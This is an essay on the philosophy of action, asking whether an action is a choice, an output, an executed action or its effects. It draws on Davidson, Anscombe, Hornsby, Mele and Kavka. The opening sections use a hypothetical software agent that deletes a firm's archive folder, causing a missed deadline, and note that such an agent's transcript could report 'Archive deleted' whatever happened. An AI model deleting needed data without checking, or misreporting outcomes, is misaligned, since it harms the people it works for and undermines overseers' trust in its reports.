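# Whether an agent's actions are its choices, its outputs or their effects

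## The steps from choosing to changing the world

An action is something an agent does, such as raising an arm, rather than something that happens to it, such as its arm twitching in sleep. Philosophers of action study this difference, while decision theorists and computer scientists have their own accounts of what an agent picks when it acts. They all have to deal with the several steps involved in acting. An agent settles on an option and sends out a signal, something carries the signal out, and the world changes. Writers disagree about which of these steps is the action and which of them an agent should answer for.

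For example, a small firm might use a software agent that consists of a language model, which produces text, and a harness, the software that turns this text into operations on files and networks. The firm's server is almost full, and an employee asks the agent to free disk space. The agent could compress old logs, ask for a larger disk, or delete a big folder called "archive". It chooses to delete the folder and outputs the command. The harness runs the command, which deletes the files. They include records the firm needs for a filing due that Friday, so it misses the deadline.

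The *choice* in this story is the agent's internal settling on one of several options, also called a "decision" or "selection". The *output* is the signal that leaves the agent, which here is a line of text and in a human is a motor command to the muscles. The *executed action* is the action the environment actually receives, here the deletion of a particular folder. An *effect* is any later change that the executed action causes, such as the vanished files, the missed deadline and any fine the firm pays the following spring.

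None of these stages guarantees the next, as some variants of the story show.

| What happens | Choice | Output | Executed action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command runs | delete the archive | delete command | deletion of the archive | files gone, deadline missed |
| The process crashes before any text comes out | delete the archive | none | none | archive intact |
| A permission rule blocks the command | delete the archive | delete command | none | archive intact |
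| The harness garbles the folder name | delete the archive | delete command | deletion of a photo folder | photos gone, filing on time |
| The server is a dummy copy, set up for a test | delete the archive | delete command | deletion of the copied archive | copy gone, filing on time |

The model writes exactly the same command whether a rule blocks it, the harness garbles it or the files are dummies. The same effects can also occur without any choice or command. If the disk fails overnight, the archive is still lost and the firm is just as late, though nobody has deleted anything.

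Engineers build these systems with a gap between output and executed action. Google's guide for developers describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model a list of functions with their names and parameters. When a function call would help with a request, the model responds with structured text that names the function and its arguments. The developer's application then looks for this text, reads the name and arguments, and runs the function. The guide states explicitly that the model does not execute the function itself. A command can therefore be blocked or altered after the model outputs it and before the application runs it.

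An agent's report can also differ from what happened. In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a trial, the full record of outputs, tool calls and intermediate results, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the disk agent could write "Archive deleted" at the end of any run in the table that produces text.

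### Three questions about what the agent did

Someone who asks what the agent did may be asking what makes something an action, how many actions there were, or which stage to judge. People often confuse these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

According to the entry *Action* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action standardly treat the question of what makes something an action as central. The meaning of the question depends on the contrast one has in mind. A fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest act in a sense that the fire does not, and a long tradition distinguishes what human beings do intentionally from both. Most discussion starts from a narrower contrast, which Ludwig Wittgenstein drew in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When I raise my arm, my arm goes up, and Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract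 my arm's going up from my raising it.

On the common reading, Wittgenstein was asking what an arm's rising has when it is an action and lacks when it is not, as when somebody tickles a sleeper. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (1980), put this in terms of conditions. That my arm rose is necessary for the truth of "I raised my arm", but not sufficient. The question is whether adding some further necessary condition would make it sufficient. Early modern philosophers such as Descartes, Hobbes and Hume answered that desires, volitions or acts of will cause the movement. Many recent philosophers give that role to intentions, which they regard as a distinct kind of mental state.

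Some philosophers do not accept the subtraction. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) attributes the question to an imagined interlocutor and argues that it rests on a category mistake that Wittgenstein himself rejected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who doubt, more generally, that an action can be built up from simpler parts. Their doubt also applies to the four stages. One can trace a command through a computer stage by stage without assuming that the action must be one of the stages or their sum.

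In the disk example, subtracting the archive's disappearance from the agent's deleting it leaves the selection and the command. When a permission rule blocks the command, only those two occur. Some theories of trying, which hold that an inner act starts every movement, already count this as an action, while other theories require at least that something moves.

One can describe the same episode in many ways, which raises the question of how many actions took place. For example, the agent deleted the archive, freed the disk and made the firm miss its deadline. Donald Davidson, whose essays shaped the modern debate, used the case of a man who flips a switch, turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He counted this as one action under several descriptions, while others count several actions.

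Which stage to judge is a separate question from which stage counts as the action. Suppose the firm's manager reads in the log that a rule blocked the deletion. She reasons that the archive is safe, so the agent did nothing, so there is nothing to hold against it. The first step depends on a theory of action. The second needs a further premise, that an agent answers only for what it has done. She could accept the theory, reject the premise and take the agent off the server, because it may well select the same command tomorrow on a machine that lacks the rule. Conversely, someone could count the bare selection as an action and still think that the size of the firm's loss should decide how much anybody pays.

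### The standard picture of an artificial agent

Computer scientists describe an agent as something that takes in observations and puts out actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts upon it through effectors. The usual mathematical version comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes it as a loop. At each time step *t*, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, *S*ₜ, and uses it to select an action, *A*ₜ. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new state. The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent selects actions, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that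 it selects action *a* in state *s*. A second function, *p*(*s*′, *r*|*s*, *a*), gives the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to new state *s*′ and reward *r*.

Suppose that, given the full disk and the employee's request, the agent's policy assigns probability 0.7 to deleting the archive, 0.2 to compressing the logs and 0.1 to asking for a larger disk. Suppose also that the permission rules allow a deletion command nine times in ten. The chance that the agent deletes the archive at this step is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The risk to the firm's files depends only on this product, but retraining the model would change the 0.7, whereas stricter permissions would change the 0.9.

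The picture has a single symbol, *A*ₜ, where the disk example has a choice, an output and an executed action. Sutton and Barto describe it as the signal that represents the agent's choices, and they write that "actions can be any decisions we want to learn how to make". Setting the voltage on a robot's motor can be an action, and so can deciding whether to have lunch or turning one's attention to something. Anything that goes wrong after the selection is part of the environment's response. In one of the chapter's examples, an agent moves north, south, east or west on a small grid. If it selects "north" at the northern edge, it stays where it is and loses a point, but "north" still counts as the action it took. The blocked deletion is also an action by that convention. The convention suits learning, because the agent has to find out what follows from each selection, but it leaves open whether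 a philosopher or a court should count actions the same way.

### Where a software agent ends

The loop needs a line between agent and environment to show what has left the agent. Theorists often draw it somewhere other than the skin, which seems an obvious place for a person. Sutton and Barto put a robot's motors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton, in the environment, because they count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. In an exercise, they say a driver's actions could be defined as what she does with the pedals and steering wheel, the torques on the tires, the twitches of her muscles or her choices of where to go, and ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. The line can also be drawn beyond the body. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick,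 which may or may not count as part of the person depending on the activity.

So even for human beings, a body does not settle where the agent ends, but it does supply a default. When a person's hand opens a valve and causes an accident, investigators don't begin by asking where the person stopped. Software has no such default. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, two legal scholars and a philosopher, observe that AI systems lack bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a single conversation with a language model can jump between many chips in different parts of the world. They imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Months later, federal agents arrive because the house has been using a defense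 contractor's network without permission. Some of the programs involved no longer exist, and no one claims the one that authorized the routing. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. They present this as a legal problem, because the agent that acted has to be identified before anyone can be held to account. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, similarly requires that an observer be able to distinguish an agent from its environment and from other agents by what it causes. Identifying the agent in this way generally comes before crediting it with planning or reasoning.

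The same difficulty arises in the simpler case of the agent on the firm's server. If the agent is the language model alone, the harness is part of its environment, its output is a line of text, and the folder name was garbled after the agent produced that output. If the agent is the model together with its harness, its output is the instruction that reaches the operating system, and the garbling is the agent's own error, as a typing error is the typist's. The files and the log are the same on both accounts. Sutton and Barto's rule favors treating the model alone as the agent, as long as the model cannot rewrite the harness. Some agents can edit part of the software they run on, and the rule gives a less definite answer for them.

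### "Decision", "choice" and the brain

The vocabulary is also unsettled. Ordinary speech and much of neuroscience use "decision" and "choice" interchangeably. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, a 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, James objects that this confuses a decision, which is a private, internal event, with a choice, which always involves an overt action that others can observe. By these definitions, an agent whose process crashed before it emitted any text would have made a decision but not a choice.

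James also attacks the idea that sensing, thinking and acting are separate stages that follow one another. Reading a menu takes dozens of eye movements, each selected from alternatives, so a diner has already made many such selections before pointing to a dish. His most radical claim is that neural mechanisms cause both decisions and actions, and that decisions only appear to cause actions because the two are correlated. That claim goes well beyond the evidence against separate stages, some of which comes from recordings in monkeys. *Turning decisions into actions* (Gail, 2022) discusses a study in which Thura and colleagues compared three regions of the cortex and two nuclei of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, while rhesus monkeys performed a decision task. They concluded that a single process distributed over these regions both selects and controls movements,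 with each region contributing differently.

If that is right, there may be no moment when a monkey's choice is complete but its motor command has not begun. The later stages of the disk example are easier to separate, because the model's command and the deletion happen in different programs and an engineer can log each one. Only experiments on language models can show how cleanly a choice can be separated from an output inside them.

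## The view that deciding or trying is already acting

Some philosophers hold that an action takes place before anything outside the agent has changed. On this view, a person who raises an arm acts by trying to raise it, and the arm's rising is an effect of the act. The traditional name for the view is volitionism, from "volition", an act of will that starts a movement. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes used the word "endeavour" for the small beginnings of motion inside the body that come before walking, speaking and striking. In the 1940s the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard argued that to act is simply to will something, so the movement of a hand is a change the act causes. Jennifer Hornsby's *Actions* and Brian O'Shaughnessy's *The Will*, both published in 1980, revived the view but replaced "willing" with "trying".

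A related view holds that deciding is an action. It needs separate arguments because deciding and trying can each occur without the other. A woman may decide tonight to call her sister on Sunday, though nothing she does tonight is an attempt to call. A man who swats at a fly tries to hit it, often without having decided anything.

### The argument from failure

Suppose a woman's arm has become paralyzed overnight without her knowing. A doctor asks her to close her eyes and raise the arm. She believes she has done so, opens her eyes and is astonished to see the arm lying on the blanket.

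The argument starts from her astonishment. David-Hillel Ruben points out in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying* that her beliefs, desires and intentions cannot explain it. People often intend to do something immediately but fail to do it out of inertia or weakness of will, and they aren't amazed to find that they haven't moved. So if she is amazed, she must have not only intended to move but tried to.

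If the paralysis had worn off a minute before the doctor spoke, she would have gone about raising her arm in the same way, and it would have gone up. The two cases differ only in what her nerves and muscles did, so if she tried in the first case, she also tried in the second. People therefore try to raise their arms even when they raise them easily.

This sounds odd, because nobody says that a healthy person reaching for a cup is trying to move her arm. Candlish and Wilson explain that Hornsby and O'Shaughnessy both answer by distinguishing when such a remark is true from when it is appropriate. An onlooker who suspects paralysis can say "she is trying to raise it", and he need not take this back when the arm goes up. His doubts gave him a reason to say it but did not make it true. O'Shaughnessy adds that failure is always possible, however safe the situation looks. In a passage quoted in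 *Are you trying?*, he writes that this uncertainty gives trying "a permanent foothold in intentional action".

The last step is that the woman raises her arm by trying to raise it, but does not try by doing anything else. The trying is therefore the basic action, and the arm's rising is its result. In *Action and Trying*, McGinn uses the similar case of a patient whose physiotherapist asks him to move a paralyzed arm to challenge Davidson's remark that we never do more than move our bodies. McGinn suggests that it is more accurate to speak of trying, since a person's body can fail to move just as a heavy weight can.

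Some real patients resemble the imagined one. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quotes clinical reports of people who had lost all feeling in their limbs. When one physician held back a limb that his patient, whose eyes were closed, meant to move, the patient did not notice and supposed that the limb had reached the intended position. Another physician, Adolf Strümpell, described a boy who could sense only through his right eye and left ear. When someone held the boy's fingers still, he thought he was opening and shutting his hand.

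These patients were numb rather than paralyzed, and Ruben notes that their muscles still contracted. The reports also record that patients mistakenly believed they had moved, but not that they were surprised when a movement failed. Strümpell does describe the boy's astonishment, but it came when the doctors took off his blindfold and he saw the strange position they had put him in. William James quoted the reports for another purpose, to show that people need sensations to guide them through a series of movements. Still, the reports do establish that a person can believe he has moved when he has not, and the argument depends heavily on that.

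William James made a stronger claim about the will than Hornsby or O'Shaughnessy needed. He held that willing is complete once the idea of a movement prevails in the mind, whatever the body then does. When he wills to write, the act follows. Nothing happens when he wills to sneeze, or wills a distant table to slide across the floor toward him, but he counts all three as equally good cases of willing. Few people would say that he had tried to move the table, because trying seems to require something more like starting to do it.

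A skeptic could answer that the paralyzed woman only believes she tried, and that this false belief would leave her just as surprised. Ruben replies that anyone who believes she has tried to do something has tried to do it. He does not defend this principle, but he challenges the skeptic to explain how an otherwise rational person could be wrong about having tried. A feeling of effort will not settle the dispute, because a person can try without feeling any. Ruben cites a patient who could not move his fingers and reported that he knew what he was trying to do but felt no effort. The woman's own conviction is therefore the main evidence that she tried.

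Even if the woman tried, she may not have acted. Ruben quotes Hornsby as writing that "even if all actions are tryings, not all tryings are actions". On her view, a trying is an action only if it succeeds. Gideon Yaffe, who has written a book on attempts in the law, agrees that trying need not be an action. On Prichard's view the woman did act, because to act is to will, and she willed. In his favor, she did as much of what the doctor asked as she could, and she could have refused. It is hard to describe this without saying that she did something.

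If we grant that a program can try, the disagreement applies to the software agent in the disk example. Prichard would say that the agent still acts when a permission rule blocks its delete command, while Hornsby would say that it only tries. On her view, whether the agent's trying is an action depends on a rule it may not know about.

### Whether trying is just the movement

Critics of volitionism reply that when a woman succeeds in raising her arm, "trying to raise her arm" is only another description of what she does with her arm, so her success involves no separate inner event. *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), a dissertation on Hornsby and O'Shaughnessy, identifies tryings with physical movements that the agent performs. Ruben attributes much the same view to George Wilson and Timothy Cleveland. The view looks plausible for actions that people perform by doing something else. If a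 man tries to stop a flood by starting a pump, starting the pump seems to be his attempt. Someone else's attempt might be lowering a barrier.

Ruben objects that a single attempt can involve several actions. Suppose the man has to start the pump, lower the barrier and close a sluice, and none of these does any good without the others. He makes one attempt to stop the flood but performs three actions. The attempt cannot be identical to all three, because they are not identical to one another, and there is no good reason to identify it with only one of them. Dividing the attempt into periods, one for each action, does not solve the problem, because he may lower the barrier with one hand while closing the sluice with the other.

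A critic could say that the attempt is the sum of the actions. Ruben answers that a sum cannot lose a part and remain the same sum. But two people who disagree about whether Edmund Hillary forged a route through the Khumbu Icefall are, he says, still arguing about the same attempt on Everest. He admits that intuitions about this differ. His argument is weaker for raising an arm, where there is only one movement to match with one trying.

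The paralyzed woman is a more serious problem for the critics, because she tries to raise her arm but no movement occurs that could be the trying. They could say that trying is the movement when one occurs and something else when none does, but Ruben sees no independent reason to divide trying into two kinds. George Wilson and Cleveland instead say that the woman performs her brain activity and intends it to make her arm rise, even though she has no idea what that activity consists of.

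Ruben replies that an agent does not perform every internal event that her action requires. In an ordinary case, one might say that a man fires his neurons by moving his arm, much as Davidson's man alerts a burglar by flipping a switch. Each description depends on something the man does intentionally. The paralyzed woman moves nothing, so she does nothing intentionally that could make the firing of her neurons something she does.

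This is a good reply to George Wilson and Cleveland, but it does little to support volitionism. Ruben, who is not a volitionist, thinks the woman tries without performing any action. Wilson and Cleveland concede that she performs one, and they disagree with Prichard mainly about whether it is mental.

### Deciding as a mental action

Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action, holds that deciding is a momentary mental action. On his account, which Shepherd quotes in *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014), deciding to do something means actively forming an intention to do it, and the intention arises in that act rather than after it. Mele does not count deliberation as part of the decision. A man may spend a month weighing two job offers, but his decision takes only the moment in which he settles on one.

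Many intentions arise without a decision. A woman who comes home and takes out her keys intends to unlock the door, but she had nothing to decide because she was in no doubt about what to do. Mele distinguishes actively forming an intention from passively acquiring one, and counts only actively forming one as a mental action.

The main support for his view is how people ordinarily regard their decisions. Shepherd quotes the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who contrasts finding that one badly wants some chocolate cake with resolving to eat a piece. The desire comes over a person, but resolving seems to be something she does. Many writers on free will likewise give decisions a special place in responsibility because they think people control their decisions more directly than anything else.

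Shepherd argues that this control is hard to explain. His example is from the 1987 NBA Finals, when Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left, decided not to take it, and four seconds later made a hook shot from closer in. When Johnson made the hook shot, he had a definite idea of what he was going to do and could fit his movements to it. But before he decided not to take the earlier shot, he intended at most to decide what to do, not to decide against shooting, and an intention that open could not guide him toward one option rather than another.

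Some philosophers conclude that deciding is not something people do. Galen Strawson thinks that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu is open to the view that deciding is the automatic end of deliberation. O'Shaughnessy, who made trying central to action, also denied that decisions are intentional actions. Shepherd disagrees. He holds that people control what they decide, and he explains this control by their skill in deliberating and the role of attention in the decision itself.

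If choosing and moving are not separate stages in the brain, Mele's momentary act of deciding is hard to locate there. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* favors a model in which several possible actions compete until one wins, and verbal reasoning biases the competition without determining the result. Mele could still identify the decision with the moment when one option wins. But he and Strawson disagree about whether the person brings that moment about or merely undergoes it, and the model does not settle this.

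### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle raised the best-known objection to acts of will in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Volitionists say that a man's pulling a trigger is voluntary because a volition caused it. Ryle asked whether the volition is itself voluntary. If it is, then by the same explanation an earlier volition must have caused it, and so on without end. If it is not, then the man could not help willing to pull the trigger, and it is absurd to call his pulling it voluntary.

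The regress depends on the premise that anything voluntary is made voluntary by an earlier volition. Volitionists can restrict this premise to bodily movements. An arm's going up may be an action or a spasm, so something besides the movement has to make the difference. Trying seems different, because it does not appear to be something a person could merely undergo, like a spasm.

Hugh McCann similarly holds that a decision is intentional by nature, because in deciding a person intends to decide exactly as she does, and she needs no earlier intention. Shepherd objects that this leaves her control over the decision unexplained.

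Mele's account involves an earlier intention, the intention to decide what to do. But he allows that people acquire some intentions passively, so this one can arise when a person notices that a question is open, and the regress ends after one step. In *Deciding*, Mele (2021) also argues that ordinary decisions are counterexamples to the rule that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do it. He finds other kinds of action that break the rule too, so he is not making an exception for decisions just to stop the regress.

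These replies stop the regress, but they weaken volitionism as an explanation of action. Volitionism was supposed to explain what makes a movement an action. Volitionists answer that the movement comes from an inner act, but they have no comparable explanation of what makes the inner event an act. Ryle could also ask why a decision is up to a person if it results from an intention that merely arose in her. Anyone who traces actions back to beliefs and desires that people did not choose faces the same difficulty.

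### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that threatens the view that deciding is already acting more than the view that trying is. A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will show whether he has the intention. If he does, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, hours before he is due to drink, and he will be free to change his mind.

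The man would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, so fear of the toxin does not stop him. He first plans to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then change his mind tomorrow, but someone who plans to change his mind does not intend to drink. He then considers actually drinking it, but he knows that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in his account or not, and that drinking cannot affect this. He will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Because he can see this tonight, he cannot settle on drinking.

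The contract rules out the obvious workarounds. He may not agree to give his fortune to a party he dislikes if he fails to drink, hire a killer to enforce the plan, have a hypnotist implant the intention, or arrange to forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, he can only grit his teeth and mutter that he will drink the toxin, which is not the same as intending to drink it.

Kavka infers that intentions are not inner performances or commands that people give themselves. If they were, the man would only have to watch the clock and produce one at midnight. Kavka thinks intentions are better viewed as dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself, and a reward for having the intention is not such a reason. He concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional" and compares them to beliefs, because reasons to act constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs.

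This is awkward for Mele's account of deciding. People can do most simple things for a large enough reward. The man would stand on one leg or even drink the toxin for a million dollars, but he cannot decide to drink it when the prize is for deciding alone. If deciding is an action, it is unusual in that people can ordinarily do it only for reasons that favor some other action. The case fits Strawson's view better, since a reflex of reason would respond to the man's reasons for drinking, not to the prize. It also complicates decision theory, which treats decisions as options an agent can compare by expected value, because the man cannot take the option that pays best. Trying mostly avoids this problem because people try at the time of acting, so they don't expect to lose their reason to act before they do it.

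Kavka notes that people judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act would be rational, and in the puzzle these standards conflict. He had found the same conflict in nuclear deterrence, where a government may prevent an attack by intending to retaliate, even though it would gain nothing by retaliating after an attack.

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, agrees that ordinary people cannot win the money but disputes Kavka's explanation. In his view, a normal person who is convinced that he will have no reason to drink the toxin is also convinced that he will not try to drink it, and nobody can intend to do what he is convinced he will not try to do. To show that this conviction is what prevents the intention, Mele needs an example of someone who lacks a reason to drink but expects to drink anyway.

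He invents Ted, who always ends up drinking any toxin near him. At first Ted did it by mistake, later he did it while sleepwalking, and now an evil genius makes sure that he does, as long as the dose would not kill him. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted is certain that he will drink the toxin anyway, but not whether he will do so intentionally. Neither way of drinking it is better in itself, so Ted can simply pick one, as people do when they toss a coin. The million dollars gives him a ground for picking the intentional one. He will have no reason to abandon the intention the next day, because abandoning it would not save him from the toxin. So Ted forms the intention, expecting to receive the money in the morning and drink the toxin that afternoon.

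If Ted is possible, he drinks the toxin intentionally without any reason to drink it. This contradicts the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Elizabeth Anscombe and the early Davidson, that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. It also supports the view that deciding is an action, because Ted forms an intention to win a prize offered for the intention alone, as he might raise his arm to win a prize. Other people's failure to do so would then show only that they cannot always perform this mental action.

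Mele admits that the case is highly contrived, and a critic might say that Ted merely predicts that he will drink. Mele answers that Ted does settle something, because he controls whether he drinks the toxin intentionally. This seems right, but it depends on the evil genius, who removes the belief that stops everyone else. Mele grants that, in normal cases, reasons to intend are closely tied to reasons to act. Defenders of his account can therefore still say that deciding is something people do, but they must give up the idea that people can decide on anything they are able to do, because what a person can decide tonight depends partly on what she expects to do tomorrow.

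## The view that an action is a movement, with or without its effects

In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers he began publishing in 1963, Donald Davidson identified an action with the movement itself, whereas volitionists identify it with an earlier act that causes the movement. On his view, a woman who raises her arm performs no earlier act that makes it go up, and the effects of the raised arm are not part of her action.

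Movements can also happen to people, so Davidson needed a test for which ones are actions. He considered three ways a man might spill his coffee. The man might mean to spill it, he might mean to spill it but believe it is tea, or someone might jiggle his hand. Davidson counted the first two as the man's actions. In the second case, the man does not intentionally spill coffee, but he does intentionally spill what is in the cup, and this is the same event as his spilling the coffee. Davidson concluded that people are the agents of whatever they do intentionally under at least one description. Similarly, an officer who sinks the *Bismarck* believing it is the *Tirpitz* is the agent of the sinking, but he would not have been if a wave had thrown him against the firing button.

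The man who turns on a light unintentionally alerts a burglar. His wish for light gives him a reason to flip the switch but no reason to alert anybody. Davidson argued that this difference does not show that he performed more than one action, because people have reasons for an action only under a description. One event can be intentional when described as turning on the light and unintentional when described as alerting the burglar.

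He credited this way of counting to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which contains the most famous example in the debate. A man moves his arm up and down, operates a pump, refills a house's water supply from a source that someone has contaminated, and poisons the people who live there. Anscombe picked out intentional actions by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. The answers here are that he is moving his arm to pump, pumping to refill the water supply, and refilling it to poison the household. Each answer gives the intention with which he does the thing asked about, and Anscombe took all four descriptions to be of one action. If his pumping also scares a squirrel, "scaring a squirrel" truly describes what he is doing but isn't part of this series.

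Anscombe also imagined a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By her test he does not poison anyone intentionally, and she then asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life, suggests that anyone who wants to hold him responsible could ask instead whether he knew, or should have known, that "poisoning the household" was a true description of his pumping.

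### Why Davidson stopped at the movement

The man poisons the household by refilling the tank, refills the tank by pumping, and pumps by moving his arm. Davidson argued that such a series always ends in a bodily movement, which is the basic action.

One objection is that the man must do something even earlier, since he moves his arm by contracting his muscles and perhaps by making something happen in his brain. Davidson granted that he causes these events, but held that doing something that makes his arm move is the same action as moving his arm, not a cause of it. Another objection is that some basic actions include more than bodily movements. A woman tying her shoelaces cannot say how her fingers move without mentioning the laces, and she probably could not make the same movements without them. Davidson answered that she can describe the movements well enough as the ones needed to tie her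 laces, which describes a cause by mentioning its effect.

Even if every basic action is a movement, we still need to explain how the movement is related to an action such as killing someone. Davidson used the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, and argued that the killing was the movement of her hand. In moving her hand, she did something that caused his death, and to do something that causes a death is to kill. After that movement, she had nothing left to do. The movement cannot have caused a separate act of killing, because it was already enough to cause his death, and a further act would have been pointless. Nor is the killing a longer event that starts with the movement and ends with his death.

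Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In 1979 he added a note warning that the sentence is misleading out of context, since someone who moves the earth seems to do more than move his body. He meant that people move earth, build dams and murder one another by moving their bodies, and that there is no additional action beyond the movement.

### The accordion effect

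Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way descriptions of an action stretch to include its consequences. If a man moves his finger and this makes a light come on, he has turned on the light. If the light alerts a burglar, he has alerted the burglar. Each consequence adds another thing he did, whether he intended it or not, as long as he did something intentionally to begin with.

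Davidson noticed that people describe agents, but not other causes, as doing what their movements bring about. If Jones swings a bat and the ball he hits breaks a window, Jones broke the window. The ball broke it too. But nobody says that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement was also a cause. The pattern is less clear when a second person acts in between. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford dead, Jones certainly did not shoot Clifford, and Davidson left open whether Jones killed him.

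Feinberg wrote of puffing out an action to include an effect, and J. L. Austin of a single term that covers a smaller or larger stretch of events. Taken literally, these remarks suggest that an action has its effects as parts, so that the queen's killing of the king includes his death. Davidson thought this confused a description with the thing described. In his version of the accordion metaphor, the accordion is the action, which stays the same size while its descriptions get longer.

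### One action for each property

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman counted actions much more finely, distinguishing them by their properties. Moving one's arm, pumping water and poisoning a household are different properties, so the man at the pump performs at least three actions at once. By the same reasoning, pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling are three actions, even if he pumps only once.

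Anscombe complained that this is like treating the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two people, when Dickens wrote both. The University of Notre Dame course notes *Act individuation and basic acts* make the same point with someone typing on "the laptop" and on "the computer on my desk", which are the same machine. Goldman's view also rules out some ordinary reasoning. If the table in the room is brown, then the table in the room is the brown table. Likewise, if the man's pumping took place at noon, it seems to follow that his pumping was his pumping at noon, but Goldman has to deny this.

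Other philosophers have looked for an intermediate principle for counting actions. David Charles reads Aristotle as distinguishing actions by the capacities people exercise in them. Pumping quickly exercises the same capacity as pumping, so it is not a further action, but poisoning exercises other capacities, so it is. This gives more sensible totals, but we would still need a way to count capacities without first counting actions.

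### When did he poison them?

Suppose the man pumps on Monday and the household dies on Friday. If his killing them was the movement of his arm, it was over on Monday. On Wednesday, then, he has already killed them, although they are still alive.

Davidson at first accepted this and tried to make it sound less strange. In a 1969 paper he imagined someone who poisons a spaceship's water tank while the ship is still on earth. The traveler drinks from the tank on reaching Mars and dies. People do not call the poisoning a killing until the traveler dies, but it may have been one all along. Davidson thought that "You have killed him" sounds less paradoxical as the death becomes more certain.

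In 1985 he replaced this answer with a better one. He now argued that "Arthur destroyed the plane" reports two events. Arthur did something, such as planting a time bomb, and this caused the plane's destruction. When the events happen on different days, a full answer to "When did he destroy it?" gives both dates. There is still only one action, which happened when Arthur planted the bomb, but people can describe it differently later. A man may become a grandfather after his death, when a grandchild is born, without anything new happening to him. In the same way, the pumping becomes a killing on Friday, though the man finished it on Monday.

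The question can matter in court. Davidson recalled a manslaughter case in which two drunken men, Thomas and Humphries, fought on an Irish ship about fifteen miles off the Welsh coast, and Humphries went overboard and was lost. Thomas's lawyer argued that an Irish court had no jurisdiction because the crime included the death, which had happened in the sea. The appeal failed. Davidson was unimpressed by the court's reasoning but thought the result was right, because all of Thomas's actions took place on board.

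If an action includes its effects, as the lawyer assumed, the poisoning at the pump lasts from Monday to Friday. This avoids the conclusion that the killing is over before anyone has died. But it also implies that the man is still killing people while he sleeps on Tuesday night, and that if he dies on Wednesday, his action continues for two days after his death. Defenders of the view can say that an action may have parts in which the agent does nothing. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of the connection between an action and somebody's acting.

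Goldman's view solves less of the problem than one might expect. Because he separates the poisoning from the pumping, the poisoning need not have happened on Monday. But he still has to say when it happened, and the possible dates are the same as before.

Several philosophers reject the demand for a date, or at least a precise one. *When Did the Killing Occur?* argues against Davidson's dating of killings before the victim's death, and also against dating them to the death itself, when the killer may be doing something else or be dead. It concludes that people can date a killing, but less precisely than a shooting. Ruth Weintraub went further and suggested that killings have no temporal location at all. *Events, processes, and the time of a killing* (2020) argues that a killing is a process, so it is a mistake to look for an event that is the killing. Davidson's later answer already explains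 why a precise date is hard to give, without adding a new category of things, but anyone who accepts it must admit that "He killed them on Monday" is at best part of the truth.

### The substitution argument

Goldman and Judith Jarvis Thomson used the timing problem to argue against counting only one action. The man moved his hands before he poisoned the household, and his moving his hands caused the poisoning. If the moving and the poisoning are the same action, either name can replace the other in these statements. It would then follow that he moved his hands before he moved his hands, and that his moving his hands caused itself.

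Anscombe replied that one cannot always substitute names in this way. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but he did not intend to marry his mother. Perhaps substitution also fails with "before" and "caused", as it does with "intended". Davidson could not easily use this reply, because he thought that whether one event causes another does not depend on how people describe them.

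The conclusions might also sound odd but be true, like "He married his widow". That seems right for the claim that the man had killed the household by Monday night. It is much less convincing for the claim that he moved his hands before he moved his hands, which is false. Philosophers who regard actions as processes can answer that the hand movements might be an early stage of the poisoning, in the sense that an acorn precedes and causes an oak although there is only one organism.

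The most direct reply uses Davidson's distinction between what a person does and what happens as a result. "The poisoning of the household" can mean the man's act or what happened to the people in the house. His moving his hands was his act, so it came before and caused only what happened to them. The argument works only if the phrase switches from one meaning to the other.

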